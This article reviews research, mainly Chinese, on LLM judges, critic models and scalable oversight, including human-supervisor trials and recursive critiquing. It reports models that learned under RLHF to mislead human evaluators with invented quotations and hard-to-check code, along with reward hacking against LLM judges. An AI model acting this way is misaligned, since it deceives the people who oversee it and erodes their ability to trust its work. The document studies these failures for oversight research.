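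CheemsBench, the test set in the CHEEMS project, measures more general preferences in Chinese. It has 2,492 prompts with five answers each, and real users wrote slightly more than half of the prompts. Different annotators compared the answers three at a time, in five overlapping groups. When their preferences formed a circle, an algorithm merged the answers involved into a tie. People's combined preferences can therefore be circular too, though these circles may only reflect differences between annotators.

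The best existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8% on RewardBench, but on CheemsBench it judged about 75% of pairs correctly and ranked all of a prompt's answers correctly only about 32% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter version of CompassJudger-1 judged 74.5% of pairs correctly on prompts from public data sets and 69.2% on prompts from users.

Wen and colleagues also compared human and GPT-4o labels as training data. A reward model trained on about 38,000 human comparisons scored 0.647 overall, while one trained on about 332,000 GPT-4o comparisons scored 0.549. The human-trained model had an advantage, since annotators had labelled its training data and the benchmark by the same procedure. But when the team filtered GPT-4o's labels with a reward model trained on human labels, the score for GPT-4o's labels rose to 0.632.

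### When judges agree

Agreement among judges, like a majority vote, is less reliable when the judges make the same errors. If three judges are each right 70% of the time about which of two answers is better, a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time when their errors are independent but only 70% of the time when their errors are identical.

LFQA-E shows how misleading agreement can be. Fan and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

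kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On the English questions, Auto-J and DeepSeek-V3 had a kappa of −0.12, slightly below chance agreement. Their kappa was 0.54 on the Chinese questions, although both judges were less accurate there. Ignoring ties, and assuming that each judge chose the two answers equally often, a kappa of 0.54 means that they gave the same verdict on about 77% of pairs. Given their accuracy, they would both be wrong on the same 36% of pairs, roughly, compared with 22% if their errors were independent.

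Shared errors are a particular problem when models also supply the answer key, as they did for Zhang, Li and colleagues. A judge is then marked right for repeating the key's mistakes and wrong for avoiding them.

### Reliability under training

The answers in a fixed test set weren't selected to score well with the judge, but training a model on the judge's scores favors answers that do. Suppose a judge overrates one kind of bad answer that makes up one in a thousand test items, which lowers its test score by a tenth of a point. If a model trains on this judge's scores, that kind of answer may become common. The judge would then be much less reliable on the model's new answers, even though its test score would stay the same.

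Reward hacking means that a model earns a high reward without doing the task well. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), from Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, describes training models to predict what would happen after an action, such as which objects a household robot would find on a table. The researchers report that an LLM judge was more susceptible to reward hacking than a simpler reward, which measured how close the prediction was in meaning to what actually happened. The simpler reward needs a real outcome for comparison, so it cannot replace a judge where no such outcome is available.

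The CheemsBench paper tested its benchmark under a milder form of this pressure. In the test, 26 reward models each chose the best of 32 answers, and the paper measured how well the benchmark predicted the quality of those choices. The benchmark predicted quality better with human labels than with labels from GPT-4o. Choosing among 32 existing answers still puts much less pressure on a reward model than training does, because training can produce kinds of answers that the original model would almost never write.

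### Ranking models and approving answers

As with CritiqueLLM, errors on single answers may do little harm when the aim is to rank models. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of questions, and a judge picks the better answer 75% of the time, with errors that favour neither model. A will win 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the comparisons. Over 1,000 questions, chance would usually move this figure by no more than about 3 points, so A still comes out ahead, though by less than it should. A bias that favours one model does not average out. If the judge prefers long answers and A writes short ones, the judge may rank A below the other model, and adding questions would make that wrong ranking look more certain.

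Oversight often depends on single verdicts. If a judge misses one serious fault in twenty, and its misses are independent, it has a 64% chance of approving at least one of twenty flawed proofs.

One response is to have people decide the cases where a judge gives inconsistent verdicts. Wang, Li and colleagues tried this with the 80 comparisons from their position-bias study. They measured how much GPT-4's verdicts varied across repeated runs with the answers in both orders, and had people decide the most variable 20%. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, slightly above the individual annotators' average of 71.7%, at an estimated cost of $23.10, compared with $30 for a human annotator.

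The human verdicts on those 16 comparisons were apparently the same majority verdicts used as the answer key, so they were right by definition. They corrected nine of GPT-4's errors, where a random choice of 16 would have corrected about six. The other 21 errors were among the 64 comparisons left to GPT-4, which the method did not select for human review because GPT-4's verdicts on them had varied less.

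## Experiments with human supervisors

A critic helps a supervisor only if the supervisor judges better with its critiques than without them. OpenAI's two early studies measured this directly, but most of the Chinese work described so far measured other things, such as agreement with labels or the quality of revised answers. Three studies with first authors at Chinese institutions put people in the supervisor's position. Jiaxin Wen of Tsinghua University led two of them in 2024, using models that are now old. Xueru Wen of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the third in 2025. It tested whether people can supervise a model by criticising critiques of its answers.

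### When wrong answers become more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. People evaluated the outputs of two 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF. Most of the co-authors worked at American universities or at Anthropic.

One model answered questions about stories that averaged around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. The team sampled 250 questions for each task.

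The team designed the training rewards to imitate human judgment. For the stories, it tried two reward models, one trained on verdicts people gave on similar arguments without a time limit and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had shown that people typically write two or three simple tests.

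| Task and reward | Change in human approval (points) | Human judgments that were wrong (%) | Wrong outputs that people approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models gave barely more correct outputs after training. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless.

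Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the evaluators' comments suggest that the trained one did so more convincingly, for example by making up quotations full of economic statistics. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

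The paper presents these results as a consequence of ordinary RLHF, which is doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported serious problems with the story experiment. During training, the model saw only a short opening of each story, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. The reward models did not see the story at all. The model could therefore learn to give convincing answers but had almost no way to learn which answers were correct.

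When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model with step-by-step reasoning, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy was close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the model or the reasoning also made some difference. They did not rerun the human evaluation, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment.

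A version of their post titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from the original team, who argue that cutting off long inputs is common in training software and that hiding the story imitates people who have no time to check it. This defence makes the study more relevant to oversight than to everyday RLHF. A supervisor who cannot check the evidence is in much the same position as those reward models, and the human results show how persuasive a model can become when trained on such a supervisor's approval.

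### Splitting programs into parts

A few months earlier, Jiaxin Wen, Zhong and colleagues had tested a way to help people with work they find hard to check. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), GPT-4 divided a long program into short functions, each with a description of its purpose. The divided program had to give the same outputs as the original on the test cases, which ruled out handing people the solution, so the division made the fault easier to find without repairing it.

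The team defined the value of a division A_d by how people fared when they repaired it:

η(A_d) = ∫ eval(A_d^t) dt, from t = 0 to T

Here A_d^t is the program after a person has worked on it for time t, and eval is the share of tests it passes at that point. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until someone repairs it completely, and T is 20 minutes. A repair after 10 minutes gives 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 14, and a repair after 5 minutes gives 0.4 × 5 + 1 × 15 = 17.

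To find out which divisions help, the team had people repair programs that GPT-4 and other models had divided in different ways, then write down what helped or hindered them. The team gave GPT-4 five pairs of examples in its prompts, each with a more helpful and a less helpful division. GPT-4 then criticised a first division, revised it and chose the best version. People never read these critiques, which were used only to improve the material they worked on.

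Thirty programmers took part, 11 of them experts, including six medallists from national or international informatics olympiads. The test set had 30 competition problems, each with a faulty program by GPT-4. These are the shares of programs that people repaired completely, in percent:

| | Original program | Divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0 | 63.3 |
| Experts | 56.7 | 90.0 |

With help, the non-experts did slightly better than experts without it, by two problems out of 30. They also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to write programs that passed 68% of the tests. The help made little difference on easy problems but a large difference on hard ones.

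The experiment is strong evidence that a model can improve people's work on a difficult task, but the task was narrower than oversight. Every program had a fault, so the participants only had to find and fix it, while a supervisor must also decide whether a fault exists. GPT-4 had failed all 30 problems and the non-experts repaired nine of its programs without help, so it is not clear that they were weaker than GPT-4. The team did not test subtle errors designed to mislead people, and the non-experts were still competent programmers.

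People were also bad at judging which of two divisions would help them more. When they repaired neither, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4, with its examples, was right 78.1% of the time. Studies that ask people which critique they prefer, such as the evaluations of Auto-J and CriticGPT, may have the same weakness, because people may not prefer the critique that helps them most.

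### Recursive self-critiquing

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, returned to critiques that people read. Xueru Wen and Jie Lou, of the company Xiaohongshu, had also led the CHEEMS project. They start from the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They argue that writing a critique is also a kind of production, so checking a critique should be easier than writing one. They also hypothesize that this holds at every further level, much as a manager can assess a subordinate's report without redoing the work.

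The protocol has the following levels:

answer: R(Q) → (T⁰, A⁰)

critique: C¹(Q, R₁, R₂) → (T¹, A¹)

critique of critiques: C²(Q, R₁, R₂, C¹₁, C¹₂) → (T², A²)

Q is a multiple-choice question, T is the written reasoning, and A is the option chosen. The writer of C¹ reads two answers to the question. The writer of C² reads the same answers and two critiques of them, and the writer of C³ also reads two examples of C². A critic at any level can reject all the earlier answers and critiques, whereas the judge of a debate must pick one of two opposing sides.

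One example in the instructions has a passage about traditional crafts and a question about which option does not show the value of passing them on. One person chooses A, about farm tools. Another chooses B, about medical pottery, because the passage mentions pots for food and daily life but not for medicine. Two critics read these answers and both choose B. A C² critic then agrees that the answer is B, but finds one critic's argument against A weak.

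Only the answer B counts towards accuracy in this experiment, so the C² critic would score the same after accepting the weak argument or working out the question alone. Xueru Wen and colleagues measured how well people answer a question after reading other people's attempts, which is a related but different skill from judging whether a critique is sound. Extra material can help even if it was not written about the answer under review. For example, Jin and colleagues found that good critiques from a weak model could improve a stronger model's answer, though they were not necessarily written for it.

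### People judging people's work

The 32 participants all had bachelor's degrees, 22 of them in science or engineering, and most worked full-time as data annotators. They answered and criticised questions from five sources, with 64 questions from each:

- CET-6, an English test for university students that few of them had passed
- the easier mathematics questions in the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination
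- Chinese reading questions from the Gaokao
- civil service examination questions on logic, language and quantities
- civil service puzzles about sequences of figures.

Participants had about 20 minutes per question at each level. The team assigned them to different levels at random, so everyone took part in several.

Higher levels use more labour, because someone has to write the earlier answers and critiques. The team counted every contribution as one unit. A C² critique then costs five units, for two answers, two critiques and the C² critique itself. Five units would also pay for a vote among five answers, or for two answers and a vote among three critiques of them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

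| Examination | One answer | One critique | One C² critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 English | 49.11 | 58.13 | 60.94 | 55.80 | 60.78 |
| Gaokao mathematics | 66.29 | 82.50 | 90.62 | 81.81 | 86.61 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.56 | 78.65 | 84.38 | 79.69 | 84.38 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.00 | 75.00 | 79.69 | 78.12 | 77.08 |
| Civil service questions | 69.69 | 84.38 | 85.94 | 83.59 | 84.90 |

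Accuracy rises across the first three columns in every row, most in mathematics. But a single answer takes one unit of labour and a C² critique takes five, so much of the rise could come from the extra labour. With equal labour, C² scored 0 to 4 points higher than the vote of three critiques, 1.6 on average.

With 64 questions, the standard error of one accuracy figure is √(p(1 − p)/64), or between 4 and 6 points here. A single question is worth 1.6 points, so even the lead in mathematics amounts to two or three questions. The error in the difference may be smaller because both methods were tested on the same questions. C² also scored at least as high as the vote in every row. The results are compatible with a small benefit or none. The vote of three critiques beat the vote of five answers by 2.9 points on average, though it did slightly worse on the figure puzzles.

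The team used a second baseline, naive voting, to check that C² critics were not just following the majority. It gives one vote to each of the two answers and two critiques that a C² critic has read. C² clearly beat it, for instance by 90.62% to 81.25% in mathematics, but this baseline is easy to beat. Naive voting scored lower than one critique alone in all five rows, so a C² critic who ignored the answers and copied either critic would also have beaten it on average.

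On two examinations, the team added a third level, C³, which requires seven units. Accuracy reached 67.19% in English and 93.75% in mathematics, compared with 63.28% and 91.15% for the best vote using the same number of units. The leads again amount to two or three questions.

The evidence that the higher levels are easier is somewhat better if easier means quicker. On four of the five examinations, writing a C² critique took less time than answering, and in Gaokao Chinese the average fell from 17.81 to 10.25 minutes. People were also more confident at the higher levels. They may have been quicker and more confident simply because they could see that the earlier writers agreed.

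### People judging a stronger model

Xueru Wen and colleagues then had the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 write the answers and the lower-level critiques, while a person wrote the last critique. They also used harder questions, taking the mathematics ones from the last two multiple-choice items in Gaokao papers and the English ones from TEM4, an exam for students majoring in English.

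Three of the four pairings of model and examination put people at a real disadvantage, with the model's own answers between 18 and 31 points more accurate than theirs. In mathematics the smaller model was only about 2 points ahead. The table gives people's accuracy in percent, with the average accuracy of the model's latest outputs in brackets:

| Examination and model | Working alone | After two answers | After two critiques | After two C² critiques |
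|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 43.75 | 53.12 (46.09) | 56.25 (47.66) | 54.69 (50.78) |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.75 | 68.75 (63.28) | 70.31 (61.72) | 65.62 (64.06) |
| English, 7 billion | 34.38 | 59.38 (52.34) | 67.19 (61.72) | 64.06 (64.84) |
| English, 72 billion | 34.38 | 67.19 (65.62) | 64.06 (65.62) | 71.88 (67.97) |

People did far better with the model's help than alone, but copying one of its answers would have produced most of that gain. A more useful comparison is with the scores of the outputs they had just read, shown in brackets. People did better than those outputs in 10 of the 12 cases, and by 4.2 points on average over all 12. Most of the leads are too small to mean much individually, but together they suggest that people added something to the work of a model that was better at the questions than they were alone.

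The evidence for recursion is weaker. Averaged over the four rows, people scored 62.1% after reading two answers, 64.5% after also reading critiques, and 64.1% after adding C² critiques. In three rows, people got one to three fewer questions right with C² critiques than without them, and in the fourth they got five more right. These results are not evidence that a longer chain of critiques helps people supervise a stronger model. The paper also doesn't report a vote among Qwen's own answers for this experiment, so it is unclear whether a few more answers from the model would have done as well as a person.

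The choice of questions favoured the human critics. The team removed every question that the models always got right or always got wrong, because uniform outputs would have made the method impossible to test. On the remaining questions, two answers from the same model would often disagree, and one of them would often be right.

If the model is right half the time and its two answers are independent, both are right on 25% of questions and exactly one is right on another 50%. A person who accepts the answer when both are right, and picks the right one in 60% of the split cases, scores at least 25 + 30 = 55%, 5 points more than the model. But when the model always gets a question wrong, the person has to find the right answer without help. Supervisors most need to catch these errors, and the experiment excluded them.

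Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On the English questions, people working alone were right about a third of the time, yet rated their confidence at an average of 3.2 out of 5.

Judged by the four conditions for oversight, this is the most relevant Chinese trial so far. Neither the people nor Qwen had an answer key, most of the comparisons involved a stronger model, and the team measured the final human judgment. But Qwen had not been trained to win these people's approval. Jiaxin Wen's story experiment shows how much such training can matter, at least when the reward cannot reflect the evidence.

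### Whether critiques are easier to judge

Xueru Wen and colleagues tried the same protocol on several models, with questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In most cases, critiques at every level did little or no better than the first answers. They then tested only harder questions, which a model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. On these, first-level critiques did better than the answers on all five data sets for both models tested, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B.

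Part of that improvement comes from how the questions were selected. Keeping only questions on which the answers did badly lowers the score for answers, so almost any second attempt would look better by comparison. The selection should have less effect on comparisons between levels of critique. C² scored higher than C¹ in three of the ten combinations of model and data set, and lower in the other seven.

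A further test shows that this happened because the models mostly chose between the answers they were given. When exactly one of two answers was right, Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly 55.5% of the time, but when both were wrong it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time. Given two wrong answers, Gemma found the right one in 13.6% of cases at the first level, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. A longer chain made it less likely that an error shared by both inputs would be corrected.

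Lan and colleagues had also found that models are worse at rating critiques than at rating answers. In CriticEval, the average correlation between models' ratings and human ratings was 0.3575 for answers and 0.2297 for critiques, even though the models could consult a reference critique when rating critiques. This seems to contradict the claim that criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, but three differences between the studies explain much of the conflict.

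CriticEval measured how well models rated the quality of a critique on a scale, while Xueru Wen's experiment measured how well participants chose the right option. In the crafts example, a C² critic could choose B and still misjudge how good either critique was.

The material also differed. Lan and colleagues deliberately collected answers of low, medium and high quality, but took their critiques from four models known to be good critics. If those critiques were more alike in quality, they would be harder to rank, which would lower the correlation even if critiques were no harder to judge than answers. On mathematics and code, the models judged critiques slightly better than answers (23.06 against 18.53), but on language tasks they judged critiques much worse (3.12 against 27.29). In the experiments with people, C² also brought its largest gain in mathematics.

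Finally, the subjects were people in one case and models in the other, and this difference alone probably explains part of the conflict. Xueru Wen's team tested models with the same protocol and measure as people, and the models still showed no consistent gain from C¹ to C². People gained 4.6 points on average between these levels, without adjusting for the extra labour.

The two studies therefore give some support to the claim that people find critiques easier to judge, if "easier" means reaching the right answer more quickly after reading more material. Neither study tested the claim in a stricter sense. That would require the same people to say which answers and which critiques contain errors, and a record of the true errors to check their judgments against. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for research on oversight, could supply some of the data.

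### Newer trials

Trials in which people judge with the help of a critic model still seem rare in Chinese research from 2025 and 2026. SCRIT, CTRL, DeepCritic and DeepSeekMath-V2 include no such trials.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a paper submitted to ICLR 2025 after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. All four found rating the paper this way easier than writing a full review.

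A research paper has no single correct rating, so the trial cannot show which ratings were better. But the four people who shared a critique agreed with each other much more closely than the original reviewers had. With one paper and four people, this could be chance. A shared critique could also lead its readers to the same opinion, and then their agreement would be weak evidence that the critique was right.

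## What researchers say the work is for and how it is used

Trials with human supervisors may be rare because most of these teams had another goal. In their papers' introductions, they mostly describe the practical problem that evaluating a language model takes too much labour or money.

### Stated aims

Cao and colleagues present CompassJudger-1 as a way to cut costs and make results repeatable. They argue that human evaluation of open-ended answers is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. Many researchers therefore turned to GPT-4, but OpenAI charges for every call and reveals little about how the model works. A judge that anyone can download solves part of the problem, because other researchers can run the same version years later.

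Ke and colleagues, who built CritiqueLLM, asked directly whether a trained critic could replace GPT-4 as an evaluator. Their reasons for wanting one were cost, unstable service and the risk of leaking data to an outside company, and they attributed the same motives to the teams behind PandaLM and Auto-J. In an early version of their work, they trained critics of three sizes and measured how closely the scores correlated with human ones when no reference answer was available:

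| Evaluator | Single answers | Average scores of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| CritiqueLLM, 6 billion parameters | 0.240 | 0.797 |
| CritiqueLLM, 12 billion | 0.336 | 0.909 |
| CritiqueLLM, 66 billion | 0.428 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4 | 0.503 | 0.987 |

The 6-billion-parameter version described earlier came later, was trained on more data, and did better than the smallest model here. The largest critic could nearly replace GPT-4 for ranking models. But GPT-4 was itself mediocre at judging individual answers, so even a critic that matched it perfectly would not give a supervisor a reliable check.

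Ke and colleagues also describe critiques as "scalable feedback". They mean that a model can write many critiques and other models can improve by reading them, which is a different goal from scalable oversight.

In the abstract of CriticEval, Lan and colleagues give self-improvement and scalable oversight as reasons to study critique. But their review of how researchers have applied critique so far sorts the work into automatic evaluation and self-improvement, with no category for oversight.

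The papers on SCRIT and recursive self-critiquing both originally had "scalable oversight" in their titles, though the SCRIT paper was later retitled. The term meant different things in the two papers, since only Xueru Wen and colleagues, who wrote the one on recursive self-critiquing, had a person make the final decision.

How developers have used judges and critics is better evidence of the research's purpose than what papers say in their introductions. A handful of papers cannot establish what a whole field is for, and authors write introductions partly to persuade reviewers.

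### Leaderboards

CompassJudger-1 is part of OpenCompass, Shanghai AI Laboratory's platform for testing language models, which also publishes a leaderboard. While training its language model InternLM2.5, the laboratory used strong judge models to assess answers to internal test questions. About 20,000 of those judgments later went into CompassJudger-1's training data.

The laboratory's benchmark for judges, JudgerBench, is designed around this kind of work. One half measures how often a judge agrees with the votes of ordinary users. For the other half, ten closely matched models from the leaderboard answered 400 questions, and GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers count as correct. The results, with correlations multiplied by 100, were:

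| Judge | Human votes, English | Human votes, Chinese | Same verdict as GPT-4o | Correlation with GPT-4o's model scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.4 | 60.8 | 100 | 100 | 81.8 |
| CompassJudger-1-32B | 61.4 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 96.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.5 | 59.0 | 68.1 | 93.7 | 70.6 |

GPT-4o gets full marks in two columns that measure agreement with its own judgments. It leads CompassJudger-1-32B by 9.1 points in the overall average but by only 2.3 points on human votes.

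Cao and colleagues write that their judges achieve over 95% of GPT-4o's judging capability. The figure is based on the correlation between a judge's average scores for ten models and GPT-4o's, and only these averages matter for a leaderboard. On individual questions, though, the 32-billion-parameter version gave the same verdict as GPT-4o 72% of the time. Exact agreement is a strict measure, because one of the four sets of questions allows five different verdicts.

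### Training data and rewards

Developers also use critics to choose training data. Lan and colleagues describe how the team behind ChatGLM-Math, a mathematical version of Zhipu AI's chat model, trained a critic to score the model's answers and then used the scores in two ways. In rejective fine-tuning, the model trains only on answers that the critic rated highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Huang and colleagues give the quantity that DPO makes as small as possible:

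−log σ( β log [P(better) ÷ P₀(better)] − β log [P(worse) ÷ P₀(worse)] )

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, P₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the total by making the better answer more likely than it was at the start and the worse one less likely. The critic affects training only by labelling which answer is better. If the label is wrong, training pushes the model just as strongly towards the worse answer.

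DeepSeek went further and used model judgments directly as rewards, for open-ended questions in DeepSeek-V3 and for proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2. InternLM2.5, ChatGLM-Math and the DeepSeek models are therefore documented cases of Chinese models developed with the help of judges or critics. In each case the developers chose or built the judge themselves and used it to save human labour. DeepSeek's use comes closest to human supervision, because its experts labelled some proofs with the verifier's help.

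### Safety review

Public evidence that Chinese developers use critics in safety reviews is hard to find, partly because they publish so little about safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result available by launch. SemiAnalysis counted only results for a named model, such as measurements of harmful output or of resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and excluded general claims of testing.

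The companies may have tested many of the other models privately, with or without critics. SemiAnalysis did not provide comparable figures for American developers.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, endorsed voluntary safety commitments. The pledges include dedicated safety teams, rigorous testing and more openness to outside oversight, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Critique models could help with such testing, but a general promise to test isn't evidence that anyone uses them.

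### Huang and colleagues' programme

In a 2024 position paper from Tsinghua, Huang and colleagues gave critics a central role in their plan for superalignment, which they define as scalable learning from "noisy-labeled" data when a task is too complex for experts to annotate and the model is stronger than the experts. Ordinary fine-tuning treats every example answer as correct, and RLHF assumes that people's preferences between answers are sound. Huang and colleagues expect both assumptions to fail for superhuman models.

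Calling the labels noisy may understate the difficulty, because systematic errors can do more harm than random ones. If a supervisor mislabels 20% of answers at random, a model can still learn the right pattern, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of answer. But if the mislabelled 20% are the answers that contain convincing false quotations, the model learns to invent quotations. People made systematic errors like this in Jiaxin Wen's story experiment. Huang and colleagues warn about misleading evaluations and reward hacking, but their definition does not separate random errors from systematic ones.

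Their programme covers three problems: weak-to-strong generalisation, scalable oversight and evaluation. Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. In the OpenAI experiment that introduced the term, a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. The result typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI's measure is

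performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

A weak supervisor might score 60% on a task where the strong model could reach 90% with good labels. If the strong model reaches 75% with the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap. Huang and colleagues ask which information from a weak supervisor is worth using, and whether several specialised weak models could together supervise a strong one.

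To put the programme into practice, they propose a loop of three models:

1. An attacker writes questions that the learner is likely to answer badly.
2. The learner, which is the model that developers want to improve, answers them.
3. A critic explains what is good or bad about each answer.
4. The learner improves from these critiques, and human experts give feedback on a small share of cases.

Huang and colleagues suggest training the attacker with reinforcement learning and rewarding it when the critic rates the learner's answer poorly. The attacker could then earn rewards by finding questions on which the critic wrongly rejects sound answers, and the learner could benefit from finding bad answers that the critic approves. The three models may also be versions of the same foundation model and would then probably share some errors. The loop therefore needs a critic that stays reliable when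 other models train against it, and few of the Chinese studies have tested this.

Huang and colleagues want critiques to be "scalable, faithful, and learnable". A faithful critique has reasons that can be trusted, and a learnable one is easy to use for improving the learner. DeepSeekMath-V2 later trained for faithfulness, and CTRL and similar methods for learnability. Whether a human supervisor can follow the critique is a separate matter. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues discuss help for human annotators and cite OpenAI's critics as evidence that it is promising.

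They list the copilot for human experts among several unsolved problems. Others include how to build one critic for every task, how people and models should collaborate on feedback, and how to validate an evaluator's verdicts on a superhuman model once human references no longer work. They add that deciding when experts should step in is itself a complex problem.

CompassJudger and DeepSeek-GRM are later attempts to build a general critic, but DeepSeek-GRM was weak on questions with a definite right answer. Huang and colleagues expected their loop to be feasible first in mathematics and programming. DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a prover and a verifier improve in turn, supports that prediction. Work on the copilot problem has advanced much less.

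Huang and colleagues also describe theoretical work in which self-improvement depends on how much better a model judges answers than it writes them. A model that judges no better than it writes therefore gains little from its own feedback. GPT-4's results on CriticBench's algorithmic tasks suggest that a model may sometimes judge worse than it writes. Huang and colleagues cite other studies in which repeated training on a model's own outputs made those outputs less varied.

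### How much safety research concerns oversight

For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted safety papers from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only research on frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and models for science. It found nearly 15 papers a month over the last six months of that period, up from an average of 6 a month over the seven months before. That makes roughly 130 in all.

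Alignment, defined as controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions beneficial to society, was the largest category. Scalable oversight had no category of its own, so the count does not give a percentage for it. Concordia AI mentioned only "some preliminary attempts" at scalable oversight, such as work on weak-to-strong correction at Peking University. The count also leaves out safety research on smaller models, which could exclude some work on critics.

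Concordia AI counted a research group as a main one if a member was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the research, on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, including Minlie Huang's at Tsinghua and one at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both have also built critics or judges, so the people working on evaluation and those working on safety overlap, even if a particular judge serves only one purpose.

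Concordia AI announced a new edition in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in July 2026, so the 2024 figures describe an early stage of the field. Its newsletters give a rougher picture of later work. For the first quarter of 2025, it highlighted seven technical papers, two of them on scalable oversight. One was the paper on recursive self-critiquing. In the other, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, a debate between two strong models helped a weak model become a better supervisor. A 2026 issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, featured papers on agent security, the inner workings of models and AI for science. The editors pick papers they find noteworthy, so neither selection can replace a count of all the papers published.

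### The case that evaluation leads to oversight

Supervising a model and judging it automatically both require noticing what is wrong with its answers. Lan and colleagues connect the two, arguing that the four abilities CriticEval tests are necessary for both self-improvement and scalable oversight. On this view, a team that trains a better judge to save money is also building part of what a supervisor needs, even if oversight is not its stated purpose.

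Oversight may depend on reducing the time people spend on review. OpenAI's contractors typically needed fifty minutes for each code review. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 answers would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A model that flagged the most doubtful 5% for human review would reduce this to about 420 hours. Huang and colleagues' loop, in which experts supervise only a small share of cases, depends on this kind of reduction.

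Researchers also have to start with problems on which they can measure a critic's errors, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the method works. DeepSeek used competition proofs, which experts could grade at both the start and the end of training.

The argument's weakest assumption is that skill carries over to harder material. The 420 hours are enough only if the other 95% of answers are sound, and CriticEval showed that the faults in good answers are often subtle.

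### The case that agreement is the wrong target

Critics of this view can accept that judging and supervising draw on the same skill and still object that researchers are optimising something else, because most tests measure agreement with existing labels. Suppose a judge must choose between two answers, and the labels are right 85% of the time. A judge that copies every label scores 100%, while one that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the labels, scores only about 82%. A team that selects models by this score will discard the more accurate judge.

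The half of JudgerBench that relies on GPT-4o's verdicts has this problem. Human labels are usually better, but they cover only questions that people can already judge.

Lan and colleagues compare CriticEval with nine other benchmarks and list how each one scores a critic. The metrics are accuracy, correlation with human scores, F1, the success of corrections and evaluation by GPT-4. None of them measures how much a person's judgment improves after reading the critique. If researchers need known answers to test a critic, they can also use those answers to mark the decisions people make with and without it, as OpenAI did.

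People who use judges have little reason to demand trials with human supervisors. Leaderboard operators need a sound ranking, and developers who filter training data need a better model. Funding may also discourage such trials. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no funding, and argues that the available funding determines which kinds of safety work survive. The article covers safety work in general, so applying it to critics is an inference. Still, it is easier to see who would pay for a judge that replaces paid annotators than for a trial with human supervisors, which mostly adds expense.

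These incentives also exist outside China. Google Research's CriticBench and several others of Lan and colleagues' nine benchmarks come from outside China and use the same kinds of score. AlpacaEval, ArenaHard and WildBench, the American benchmarks that Cao and colleagues cite for using GPT-4 as a judge, also exist to compare models. OpenAI's experiments with human reviewers are an exception in Western research too. Showing that Chinese teams neglect oversight more than others do would require counting papers from China and elsewhere by the same rules.
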